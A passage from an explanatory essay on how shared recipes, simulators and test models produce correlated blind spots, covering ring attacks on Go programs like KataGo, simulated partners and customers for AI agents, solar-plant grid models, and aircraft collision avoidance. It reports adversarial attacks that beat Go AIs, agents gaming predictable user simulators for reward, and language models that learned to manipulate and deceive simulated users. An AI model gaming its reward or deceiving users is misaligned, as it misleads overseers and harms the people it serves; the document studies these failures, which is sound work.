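Different developers built and trained KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. Sai is less independent, since Leela Zero's developer co-wrote the paper on it. But the open-source programs all follow the published recipe of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, and Tencent probably used similar principles for FineArt. Go therefore shows that separate teams can produce the same blind spot by following the same recipe, even when their simulator is perfect. The difference between 97% and 6% suggests that the programs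 misjudge the same kind of position but differ in how easily an opponent can lead them into it.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon won almost no games. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against a version of KataGo from May 2023, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

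Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, and trained it from scratch on its own games. After each defence, they trained new adversaries. Their results with ring attacks, together with the earlier one from Wang and colleagues, were:

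| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table does not rank the defences, but each defence was still vulnerable to a ring attack at a high level of search. People find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, but a program that has learned to handle one kind of ring can lose to another.

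The defences made attacks harder. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the nine-round version, won 81% of games against that version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Protecting a program against an attack that never changes also takes little computing power. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might remove the remaining vulnerability, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

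Training against a varied group of opponents may also reduce the problem without removing it. In the two-player game studied in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained this way were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained alone, but a specially trained opponent eventually beat each of them more than half the time.

KataGo's training continues. The project released new networks in March and April 2026 and a transformer-based one in mid-2026, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells analysis of Go games. The announcement reports stronger play and does not mention rings. It is unclear whether anyone has trained an adversary against the new network.

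### Self-play or the shape of the network

The programs that lost to Pelrine and other players all trained by self-play, and the open-source ones also all use convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. A ring can span much of the board, so this design might have caused the losses.

KataGo's main developer, David Wu, has suggested how the error could arise, in a comment that luigi quotes in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. To judge whether a group of stones is safe, a network has to work out how much breathing space the group has. Wu believes that networks learn something like walking along the group in every direction and adding up the space until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the network counts the same space several times and judges the group to be safe. Wu estimates that this method works in more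 than 99.9% of natural positions, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better one.

Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer has no convolutional backbone and learned only from its own games, but it still lost 78% of games to a ring attack. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played against it. The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional backbone. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause, but allow that the problem may be with deep learning more generally.

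The other experiment suggests that self-play is not the whole explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One was purely convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The team tested both on 24 games from Wang and colleagues' adversary and estimated that an attack had a 70% chance of succeeding against the convolutional network and a 24% chance against the mixed one.

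The shape of the network evidently matters, since changing it cut the probability by about two thirds with the same training games. But the convolutional network had the weakness even though it had never played itself. The most consistent explanation is that self-play and human games both supply too few rings. Wu notes that rings are rare in professional games as well. This is an omission in the sense used earlier, and self-play is one way to produce it. A team that switched from self-play to human games to differ from its competitors would still have had the blind spot.

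### Partners in a simulated kitchen

Go is competitive, but many controllers have to cooperate with people. Researchers often study this with Overcooked, a simplified video game in which two chefs share a kitchen and score by delivering soups. The chefs have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

Agents that train together can develop conventions that outsiders don't understand. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes earlier work in which groups of agents adapted to each other and their conventions failed with human partners. The agents' high scores with familiar partners did not reveal this problem. Researchers detect it through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

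Agents trained with copies of themselves do not necessarily share a blind spot. Suppose two chefs meet in a narrow passage and can pass each other only if both keep left or both keep right. Each agent will settle on one side by chance during training. If half of all teams' agents keep left and half keep right, two separately trained agents will both block a given person with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as expected if their failures are independent.

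Now suppose that 80% of people keep right, and both teams train with the same model of a human partner, which always keeps right. Both agents then block only the 20% of people who keep left. The probability that both fail is therefore 0.20, which is five times the 0.04 expected if their failures were independent, but still lower than the 0.25 without the human model. If the model wrongly kept left, both agents would block the 80% of people who keep right.

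Overcooked research has such a shared model. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a network to copy the moves of human players and stand in for a person. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still includes this human proxy among its comparison methods, on five standard kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026) also scores agents with human proxies in the original five kitchens. If a proxy never does something that people do, researchers who select methods by their scores with that proxy won't be testing how any of those methods respond to that behavior.

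*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested agents with real players as well as human proxies, and found that the agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents. The paper attributes this to differences in the players' experience, which is plausible because a beginner delivers fewer soups with any partner. A low score with people therefore does not by itself show a fault in the agent. The paper's count of collisions per delivery is more informative, because playing slowly does not in itself cause collisions.

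### Language models as customers

Developers of language-model agents face a similar problem when they need someone for the agent to talk to. In tau-bench, a widely used test, an agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. A second language model plays the customer and follows written instructions, such as an instruction to book a certain flight. The agent can look up and change records but must obey the company's rules. In the main check, a program compares the final database with the correct one.

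Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with people. The team recruited 451 people online, gave them task instructions and had them chat with the same agent, built on GPT-5.2. Three people played the customer in each of the 165 tasks. The team also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers, so it failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the easiest simulated customer. Most of the general-purpose language models playing the customer gave higher success rates than people did. Four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour gave lower rates, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions.

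The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, while a person might start by just asking for help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also complained less when things went wrong and often tried another approach unprompted. Training with such customers does little to teach an agent to ask for missing details or calm anyone down.

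Using several language models as customers would remove only some of these errors. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and a specialized model called UserLM-8b did so less than half as often, so a mixture of the two might come close to the human rate. But Zhou and colleagues found similar broad gaps in both domains and across the 31 models. A mixture of customers that are all too cooperative would keep that error, just as a mixture of physics engines would if they all treated a robot's foot as rigid. In a small trial on 50 tasks, instructions to behave more like a person made some features of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more human but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

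Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Lost in Simulation* with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was always GPT-4o, but its success rate on the 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which of four language models played the customer.

For the comparison with people, the team chose 18 tasks based on how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. They picked three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%, for an average of 50%. With American participants, the agent averaged 45.2%, only about five points lower. The gap was much larger at some levels. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated attempts, it succeeded with 39.0% of Americans, and on tasks where it had always failed, it succeeded with 30.8%. Some of the second difference is probably chance, because an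 agent can fail a task five times in a row without the task being impossible. Simulation can therefore give a nearly correct average but a wrong picture of which tasks fail.

The average also hid differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English, almost the same as in simulation, but only 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Competing companies that tested only with the same simulated customers would all miss this gap.

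Neither study shows exactly how an agent would do with real customers. The participants were acting out someone else's request, and some will have misread it. When Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people, they blamed the person alone for 62% and the agent alone for 24%. In 45 failures with simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone for 49%. Real customers also make mistakes, but they at least know what they want. The automatic scoring is unreliable too. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged that 71% of the conversations the program had marked as failures were successful.

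### Training with simulated customers

When developers train an agent with a simulated customer, as well as testing it with one, the agent can learn to exploit that customer's habits. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this user-simulator hacking. In the study's training runs, the same language model played the customer at two settings, one that made its replies nearly predictable and one that made them more varied. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and learned faster, which would normally suggest better training. After also testing the agents with a different language model as the customer, the study concluded that the higher rewards were a sign of over-optimization and that varied customers reduce the problem.

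The simulated customer an agent trains with also affects how well it does with other customers. In *MIMESIS* (2026), replacing GPT-5.5 as the training customer with a small model built to simulate users raised the agent's average score from 26.1 to 29.5, and the score rose with all nine test customers. But the test customers were also simulators, so they may share errors that this comparison cannot detect.

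Making simulated users more difficult during training is not enough by itself. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared agents trained with strong and weak simulated users. On one benchmark, small agents trained with weak users did no better with weak users than those trained with strong users. Their performance fell less when they moved from a strong user to a weak one, but only because they had done worse with the strong user.

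Simulated customers can also give the agent misleading grades. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* cites research in which language models trained on simulated users' feedback learned to manipulate and deceive those users.

### How widely developers share simulated customers

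Researchers share some of these tools. Both comparisons with people used tasks from tau-bench, and *Not Every User Says It All* used its successor. Seshadri and colleagues report that evaluations typically use a single language model to simulate the user. That model often comes from one of a few large AI companies, so research groups that write their own tasks may still simulate users with the same model.

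Much less is known about commercial agents. None of these studies documents which training environments AI companies buy, or whether competitors buy the same ones. The studies establish that simulated customers differ from people in similar ways. It is reasonable to infer that agents from separate companies have the same blind spots as a result, but none of the studies measured whether such agents fail with the same customers because of a shared environment. Seshadri and colleagues tested one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a second, Gemini-3.1-Pro, to check their ranking of the simulated customers, which stayed largely the same.

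## Standard equipment models in power grids

Solar plants with different owners in California and Texas have repeatedly cut their output together after a short circuit on the grid, in one case at distances of up to 200 miles. Grid planners rely on computer models to check that such plants will cope with a short circuit. According to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* (2024), ten large disturbances since 2016 unexpectedly removed nearly 15,000 MW of output, about 10,000 MW of it from 2020 onwards. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the grids of the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico.) Investigators traced most of the lost output in Texas to particular protection settings, and their records can be used to examine how much of the trouble came from shared models and how much had other causes.

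### How a plant joins the grid

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, but the grid carries alternating current, whose voltage rises and falls 60 times a second in North America. An inverter converts one into the other, and software controls the conversion. Engineers call solar, wind and battery plants that connect this way inverter-based resources. A large plant has dozens of inverters or more, and a plant controller coordinates them.

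The software also includes protection, a set of rules that shut an inverter down when it measures a voltage, current or frequency outside a certain range. Shutting down can protect the equipment but harm the grid. A short circuit, or fault, lowers the voltage over a wide area until circuit breakers isolate the damaged part, typically within about three cycles, or a twentieth of a second. Plants elsewhere should "ride through" the fault, meaning they keep running during the voltage dip, because the grid needs their output immediately afterwards.

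The owner of a new plant submits a computer model of it so that planners can test it without short-circuiting a real transmission line. Planners add the model to a simulation of the grid, apply faults and check that the plant rides through and the grid stays stable. NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) describes how this works in Texas, where Texas RE is the regional reliability body. The process starts with the studies and a signed agreement between the plant's owner and the transmission company. The owner then supplies more data, and planners check that the model behaves reasonably before moving on to final data checks and a commissioning checklist. Grid operators have little power to demand changes once the agreement is signed, so a weakness that the model does not show tends to stay in the plant.

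The plant's model also goes into a system-wide case, a simulation of the whole grid that planners use for later studies. It serves there as a counterpart model when the next plant applies to connect, because planners test the new plant alongside models of all the earlier ones.

### What the library models leave out

Many owners use a standard library model, a ready-made description of a solar, wind or battery plant with adjustable parameters. Library models save work, and they run fast enough to simulate thousands of plants at once because they simplify the plants' electrical behavior.

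A transmission line carries three voltage waves, a third of a cycle apart. Library models run in positive-sequence simulations, which replace the three waves with a single balanced one and describe it only by its size and angle. The simulation advances in steps of about a quarter of a cycle, or four milliseconds. It misses voltage spikes shorter than that and any distortion in the shape of the wave. Most library models also leave out the phase-locked loop, the inverter software that tracks the grid's wave so that the inverter can supply current in step with it.

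Electromagnetic transient (EMT) models compute the waves phase by phase, in much shorter time steps. Each model usually describes one manufacturer's product, and running it takes more time and expertise. NERC and Texas RE list nine ways solar plants tripped, or shut themselves off, in disturbances up to 2021. Positive-sequence simulations can accurately represent only one, a trip on a sudden shift in the wave's angle. EMT simulations can represent eight. The ninth involves relays on the cables inside a plant, and few EMT programs include those relays.

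This is a structural error, in the sense used earlier for physics engines. An owner can enter every number correctly and still have a model that cannot trip on a two-millisecond spike. NERC accepts library models for building the system-wide case, but advises planners not to approve plants or study local reliability using library models that the manufacturer has not verified. It recommends that owners also submit a model specific to their equipment, an EMT model where the planner will use one, and a report comparing all the models with the actual product.

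### From one fault to many plants

The problem came to wide attention on 16 August 2016, when the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a fault on a major transmission line. Breakers cleared the fault in about 41 milliseconds, but solar plants cut their output by 1,178 MW. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of this to inverters misreading the grid's frequency. The true frequency never went below 59.867 Hz, but the fault distorted the voltage wave from which the inverters calculated it. They calculated a frequency of 57 Hz or less and shut down within 10 milliseconds.

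About 450 MW more was lost to momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is too low or too high. Many of these inverters took about two minutes to return to full output. The grid's operators then looked for similar cases and found that solar plants had cut their output after 11 faults between August 2016 and May 2017.

NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) uses data from 26 solar developments with inverters from ten makers. Separate makers had a reason to choose the same frequency setting, because a table in NERC's own standard listed an instantaneous trip time for 57 Hz and below. NERC reports that many makers took this to mean that their inverters had to trip at once at those frequencies, and it proposed clarifying that the standard allowed a trip but did not require one. Products with different software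 can thus fail together because their designers interpreted the same document in the same way.

The best account of a single event concerns a fault in Odessa, Texas. At 11:21 a.m. on 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power plant and short-circuited one phase. Voltage fell to 72% of normal at the plant's connecting station and to 54% at a smaller station near Alpine. A breaker cleared the fault within three cycles, and voltage recovered almost as quickly. The gas-fired plant lost 192 MW.

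No solar plant had lost its connection to the grid. Even so, solar output fell by 1,112 MW, about a quarter of what Texas was producing from large solar plants at that moment, and wind output fell by 36 MW. A fault that should have cost the grid 192 MW had cost it 1,340 MW. NERC and Texas RE divide the solar loss by cause, and their list of trip types shows which causes a positive-sequence simulation can represent:

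| Cause | Solar output lost (MW) | Can a positive-sequence simulation represent it accurately? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverters lost synchronism | 389 | No |
| Brief overvoltage at the inverters | 269 | No |
| Momentary cessation with slow recovery | 153 | Not on the list |
| Brief overvoltage on cables inside a plant | 147 | No |
| Inverters misread the frequency | 48 | No |
| Cable relay set to trip without delay on low frequency | 21 | No |
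| Unknown or not analysed | 85 | – |

The largest loss began in the phase-locked loop. A fault slightly shifts the timing of the grid's wave, and the inverters at two plants shut down if the shift reached about ten degrees, or half a millisecond. By default, they waited five minutes before restarting. All these inverters came from one maker, which said other protection would keep the equipment safe without this shutdown function. The maker was already shipping new inverters with the function disabled, but disabled it at existing plants only on request.

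The inverters' overvoltage protection also shut them down when a single peak exceeded 1.3 times the normal voltage, even if the spike lasted only a few milliseconds.

The grid operator reviewed the models of 18 affected solar plants, and 16 of those plants had library models. About 79% of the lost solar output came from causes that positive-sequence simulations cannot accurately represent, so even careful planners using those models would have missed most of the problem.

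However, more detailed EMT models already existed for 15 of the 18 plants. The grid operator, ERCOT, had required them since 2016 but had generally not reviewed the early ones for quality. When ERCOT tested the models with high voltages and sudden shifts in angle, several plants that had tripped in May rode through in both types of simulation. The EMT models could have included the missing protection but apparently did not. Replacing the library models with these EMT models would therefore have left some of the same blind spots.

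### The same plants a year later

On 4 June 2022 another arrester failed near Odessa. Breakers again cleared the fault within three cycles, but this time 14 solar plants lost 1,709 MW. Conventional plants lost another 851 MW, for a total of 2,560 MW. Grid operators keep reserves for the sudden loss of a large generator. Customers who had agreed to act as a reserve automatically cut their demand by 1,116 MW.

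Eight of the 14 solar plants had also lost output in 2021. Gravois (2022), in *2022 Odessa Disturbance Update*, sets out the causes at each plant for both years. Five of the eight were:

| Plant | Loss in 2021 | Loss in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 150 MW, lost synchronism | 133 MW, sudden shift in angle |
| C/D | 64 MW, inverter overvoltage | 56 MW, sudden shift in angle |
| I/J | 205 MW, inverter overvoltage | 196 MW, sudden shift in angle |
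| M | 147 MW, overvoltage on internal cables | 147 MW, slow recovery |
| E | 21 MW, low frequency on an internal cable | 295 MW, inverter overvoltage |

After the first event, Plant B disabled its loss-of-synchronism protection, but another protection setting then shut it down. Plant M removed the overvoltage protection that had tripped its cables, but in the second event it recovered too slowly and lost the same amount of output. An inverter has several layers of protection, and a real fault reveals only the layer that acts first, so repairing plants after each disturbance is a slow way to find all their weaknesses.

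In 2022, 385 MW of generation was lost when inverters tripped on shifts in phase angle. NERC and Texas RE had listed this trip, unlike most of the other causes, as one that positive-sequence simulations can represent. The protection is meant mainly for local distribution networks, where it stops an inverter from energizing a line that workers believe is dead. Large plants on the transmission grid do not need it. The inverter maker included it because UL 1741, a safety certification for inverters, requires it. After the event, the maker recommended raising the threshold from 15 to 35 degrees or switching the function off.

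Two plants with another maker's inverters lost 198 MW when the voltage on the direct-current side became unbalanced. The maker had seen the fault before and was already testing a software update. Gravois notes that the plants would not have to submit new models after the update, because the existing models did not include the direct-current side.

The models explain why planners did not foresee the trips, but better models would not have prevented all of this, because owners left known problems uncorrected for another year. By June 2022, plants C/D and I/J had made no corrections for the trips of May 2021. Most plants in the first investigation had told NERC and Texas RE that they planned none, and several said they had "operated as designed". Requirements to ride through such faults were missing or unclear.

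### Shared omissions, wrong numbers and common makers

NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), issued in May at NERC's highest alert level, says that planners had not predicted the major events since 2016 and that NERC's own studies could not reproduce what the grid and the plants had done. The failure to reproduce the events is more serious. Planners might have missed an event because they never simulated that fault, but investigators knew which fault to simulate and still did not get the observed result. The alert does not separate errors caused by omissions in the models from those caused by wrong numbers in them.

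NERC's 2023 survey, the *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues Report*, found that 45% of the large-scale solar fleet had loss-of-synchronism protection switched on. This protection is not a problem if its threshold is high enough, and NERC recommends at least 30 degrees. But about a quarter of the reported facilities had a threshold that made needless trips more likely. Positive-sequence simulations do not include the protection and older EMT models generally don't either, so planners across the continent could not see the risk in their usual studies. This is a shared-model error in the strict sense because it affects every plant that planners represent with these models, however carefully the owner enters its parameters.

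Wrong numbers are a separate problem. NERC (2025) compared settings for 150 plants. Owners reported the settings in use at the plant, and NERC checked them against the model file that the owner had submitted and against the system-wide case. The percentages of plants with matching values were:

| Setting | Owner's model file (%) | System-wide case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to frequency on or off | 87 | 87 |
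| Strength of response to high frequency | 40 | 30 |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41 | 46 |
| Frequency below which the plant responds | 42 | 35 |
| Frequency above which the plant responds | 40 | 33 |
| Voltage at which low-voltage ride-through begins | 38 | 27 |
| Voltage at which high-voltage ride-through begins | 52 | 37 |

Apart from the on-off setting, the system-wide case matched the reported field settings at fewer than half of the plants. Most of the mismatches were already in the owners' files, so mistakes in assembling the system-wide case can explain only a small part of them. Even a library model with all the right protection would have produced wrong results with the settings in that case.

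The mismatch rates probably overstate the problem somewhat, because they count every difference, even one that would not change how the plant behaves. Some of the reported field settings must also be wrong, since many owners had trouble finding basic information about their plants and relied on manufacturers or consultants. The values owners entered for their model's low-frequency setting matched their own model files only 54% of the time.

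If owners made these mistakes independently, the errors would partly cancel in the grid's total output, but if many owners had left the library's default values in place, the errors would go in the same direction and add up. NERC warns that the defaults are only a starting point for running a simulation and don't replace a plant's own settings. The errors in the voltage settings look less random than those in the frequency settings. For low-voltage ride-through, the model value that owners entered matched their model file 93% of the time, but matched the reported field setting only 35% of the time. Owners had apparently copied the model's number correctly, but it usually differed from the inverter's. Unchanged defaults would produce this pattern, but so would a model that nobody updated after the plant's settings changed. NERC published only the match rates, not the values, so outsiders can't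 tell which explanation is right.

Plants can also fail together because they contain the same product. The five largest makers supply 83.1% of the fleet that owners reported to NERC. At Odessa, inverters from a single maker accounted for 62% of the solar loss in 2021 and 65% in 2022, according to Gravois. Even if planners had perfect models, plants with identical software could still trip together, although planners would then know about the risk. The percentages do not show that this maker's inverters were worse than others, because a maker that supplies most of the plants near a fault will also account for most of the loss. Identical equipment also did not always fail for the same reason. In 2022, the maker's six affected plants tripped on overcurrent, overvoltage or a shift in angle, depending on the plant.

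These causes overlap. In 2021, one maker's protection caused Texas to lose 389 MW through loss of synchronism, and the models did not show planners the problem. An investigator who counted the loss only as a fault in a common product would miss why the connection studies had not caught it.

### What carries over to learned controllers

Engineers designed most of this software by hand, so power grids provide little evidence about exploitation during training. The evidence is mainly relevant to false assurance. If a simulated fault doesn't include a voltage spike, a plant will pass the test even if its engineers chose a bad threshold or its trained controller never learned to tolerate spikes.

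People can also tune a design to fit a test. NERC found that owners had based fewer than a third of their voltage and frequency settings on what the equipment can withstand. Many had placed their voltage settings exactly on the limits in NERC's standard for the voltages a plant must ride through. Those limits apply where the plant connects to the grid, but the settings act at the inverters, where voltage often rises higher or falls lower. A plant can therefore formally meet the standard and still trip during a fault that it should survive. NERC and Texas RE add that several owners could not say what equipment their settings were protecting. This required no optimizer, but the result resembles that of nuPlan's entrants, who all fitted their planners to one scoring formula.

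Eckhardt and Lee's argument about uneven difficulty also applies here. The first few milliseconds of a fault are hard for any inverter that acts on a very quick measurement, whoever made it. Because one fault disturbs the voltage over hundreds of miles, many plants face this difficulty at the same time.

### Inverters tuned one at a time

Engineers can also model the grid around a plant incorrectly. They often tune an inverter against an idealized strong grid, whose voltage hardly changes whatever the inverter does. But at the end of a long line with few conventional power stations nearby, the grid is weak, and each plant's output noticeably changes the voltage that it and its neighbours measure.

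A simplified calculation shows what can go wrong. Let v be the difference between the actual voltage and the desired one. Each inverter corrects it by supplying or absorbing reactive power, the part of its output that raises or lowers voltage, in an amount K × v. The grid's weakness X is the change in voltage per unit of reactive power. If n identical plants all respond to the last measurement, then

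next v = −(n × K × X) × v

The error shrinks if n × K × X is below 1. If it is above 1, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the voltage swings up and down by growing amounts.

Suppose K is 2. On a strong grid with X = 0.05, a single plant gives 0.1, and the error almost vanishes after one step. On a weak grid with X = 0.3, a single plant gives 0.6 and the voltage still settles. Two such plants side by side give 1.2, so every swing is 20% larger than the one before. Both plants would pass a test on the strong grid, and each would pass alone on the weak grid too. Only a simulation that contains both shows the oscillation. (Real inverters respond more smoothly than this and have limits on their output, so the swings would not grow for ever.)

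Australia had this kind of problem in West Murray, a remote area on the border of Victoria and New South Wales with long lines and many new solar farms. In September 2019 the Australian Energy Market Operator halved the permitted output of five solar farms there because its studies had shown that the loss of a nearby line could set off voltage oscillations that would not die away. The operator lifted the limits in April 2020, after engineers changed the inverters' settings.

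All five farms had inverters from the same maker, SMA, so the West Murray case cannot separate the effect of an idealized grid from the effect of a shared product. In the simplified calculation, though, using different makers would not help. If two plants have different gains, K₁ and K₂, the condition for stability becomes (K₁ + K₂) × X < 1, regardless of whose software supplies each gain. The remedy is to model the neighbours and lower the gains. Detailed simulation of the whole area also worked as planners intend, revealing the danger before a line failure did.

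### Data centres and a new common model

Planners now face the same questions about customers. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led data centres to disconnect about 1,500 MW of demand at nearly the same time. The line's automatic attempts to reconnect caused a series of voltage dips. Backup systems at some of the data centres counted the dips and switched to local power after the third within a minute. Staff then had to reconnect these sites to the grid by hand. Unlike a sudden loss of generation, a sudden loss of demand pushes the grid's frequency and voltage up.

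As with the solar plants, equipment belonging to separate owners responded in the same way to the same disturbance. The choice of scenarios matters here as well as the model, because a planner who simulates one dip at a time will never see a trip that takes three dips to trigger.

NERC's May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, reports that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads. It recommends, but does not require, that planners use PERC1 (Power Electronic Reconnecting and Ceasing) or a model with equal or better capabilities. It also suggests that they represent the computers separately from the cooling equipment and collect the settings of backup power supplies, including when the data centre will reconnect.

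A common model has advantages over none. PERC1 can represent a load that drops off and comes back later, whereas a planner who treats a data centre as an ordinary factory may assume that its demand returns as soon as the voltage does. A common format also lets neighbouring grid companies combine their models and study a loss that crosses their boundaries.

But PERC1 is another positive-sequence model. NERC says that it covers a significant portion of the behaviour expected from such simulations, and allows planners to add more detailed models, including EMT models. The record with solar plants suggests that many will use only PERC1. NERC's guidance asks plant owners for both a library model and one from the equipment's maker, but NERC found that only a small percentage of facilities had submitted both. If most planners use PERC1 alone, their studies across the continent will miss anything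 it leaves out. Data centre owners will also have to supply the model's parameter values, and solar plant owners often supplied values that did not match their equipment.

The alert includes some checks that do not depend on the model. NERC wants grid companies to install fault recorders and, where possible, to test each data centre before it enters service by raising and lowering the voltage by 10% with the computers running. This test would expose a very sensitive power supply, but it would not reproduce a dip to 72% of normal voltage, as at Odessa, or three dips within a minute, as in Virginia.

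## Shared test scenarios and reference models in certification and finance

The solar plant owners who put their voltage settings exactly at NERC's limits were tuning only to meet the requirement. Competitors who tune to the same test can all be left with the faults it misses. Regulators of aircraft, cars, banks and insurers also rely on common tests or models, and bank supervisors have argued publicly about the side effects.

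A calculation with invented numbers shows what tuning to a common test does. Two teams start with controllers that each fail in 10% of situations, independently of each other. The test covers 95% of the situations that occur in use. Both teams tune until they fail in only one of every 1,000 of those, but in the 5% that the test leaves out, they still fail 10% of the time. Then

P(one fails) = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595

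P(both fail) = 0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.00050

Each controller is now about 17 times safer, and double failures are 20 times rarer, so the test was very useful. But double failures are still 14 times as frequent as they would be if the controllers failed independently. When one controller fails, the other has an 8.4% chance of failing too, only slightly lower than the 10% before either team did any tuning. Sharing the test was enough to produce the false assurance described earlier, even if the teams shared nothing else.

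### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Airliners carry a system that detects other aircraft on a collision course and tells the pilots to climb or descend. Engineers wrote the rules of the long-serving version, TCAS II, largely by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had a computer work out the advice. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance* (2012), by Mykel Kochenderfer, Jessica Holland and James Chryssanthacopoulos, describes the method.

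The computer starts from a probability model of how the two aircraft will move, including how the pilots will respond to advice. It also has a list of costs. A near miss, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, costs a great deal. Alerting the pilots costs a little, as does reversing earlier advice. For each situation s and each possible piece of advice a, the computer calculates

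expected cost(s, a) = immediate cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest expected cost from s′)

The sum runs over the situations s′ that could come next. The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach and stores the results in a large table. In flight, the system estimates the current situation and gives the advice with the lowest expected cost.

The quality of the advice depends on the probabilities P, and pilot behavior is the least predictable part of what they describe. A table that assumes every pilot responds after five seconds could wait too long to warn a slower one. In a 2011 paper, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer optimized the logic for a range of pilot responses instead of a fixed one, which made it more robust to variation among pilots. This is domain randomization applied to a counterpart model, and it works here because the model already includes a response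 time that can be varied.

Lincoln Laboratory tests the logic with encounter models, which describe statistically how aircraft fly when they come near each other. It built these models from radar recordings of US airspace. A computer draws many encounters from a model and simulates each one with and without the system. The main result is the risk ratio, the probability of a near miss with the system divided by the probability without it. Engineers also used these simulations to adjust the penalties in ACAS X, so the encounter models influenced the design as well as the test.

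Developers of "detect and avoid" systems for drones test their products with the same models, and the committees that wrote the US standards for those systems used them too. If the recordings behind the models lack some kind of encounter, several products may go untested on it. For example, radar gives poor coverage of gliders, balloons and other unconventional aircraft, so Lincoln Laboratory built separate models of these from GPS tracks.

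Other researchers have checked ACAS X with methods that depend less on the encounter models. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues (2015) used mathematical proof to identify the positions in which a given piece of advice is certain to prevent a near miss, provided that the pilot follows it and the aircraft keep to stated limits on their motion. They compared the result with the ACAS X table of the time and found positions in which the table's advice conflicted with the proof. A proof like this covers rare positions as thoroughly as common ones, whereas a random sample of encounters may contain none of the rare ones. The proof still depends on its assumptions about how aircraft move.

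In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Ritchie Lee and colleagues (2015) used a learning program to search for sequences of pilot actions that end in a near miss. The search finds failures that random sampling would seldom reach, but it uses a model of how pilots fly to decide which failures are most probable, so it is only partly independent of that model. The developers also replayed recorded encounters and staged encounters between real aircraft, and European researchers ran their own simulations with models of European traffic. Of these checks, the European models are most like the separate simulators in the earlier calculations, but both sets of encounter models describe today's traffic and may be wrong about drones or air taxis.

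Sharing collision-avoidance logic between aircraft has a benefit that sharing a driving simulator lacks. Two aircraft with compatible systems exchange messages so that one climbs while the other descends. If their systems were incompatible, both could climb or both could descend.

### A reference driver for cars

UN Regulation 157 was the first international regulation for cars that drive themselves while the person at the wheel does something else. The UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted it in 2020, and it covered lane keeping on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under it in 2021 and BMW has since received one, so separate makers have had to satisfy the same rules.

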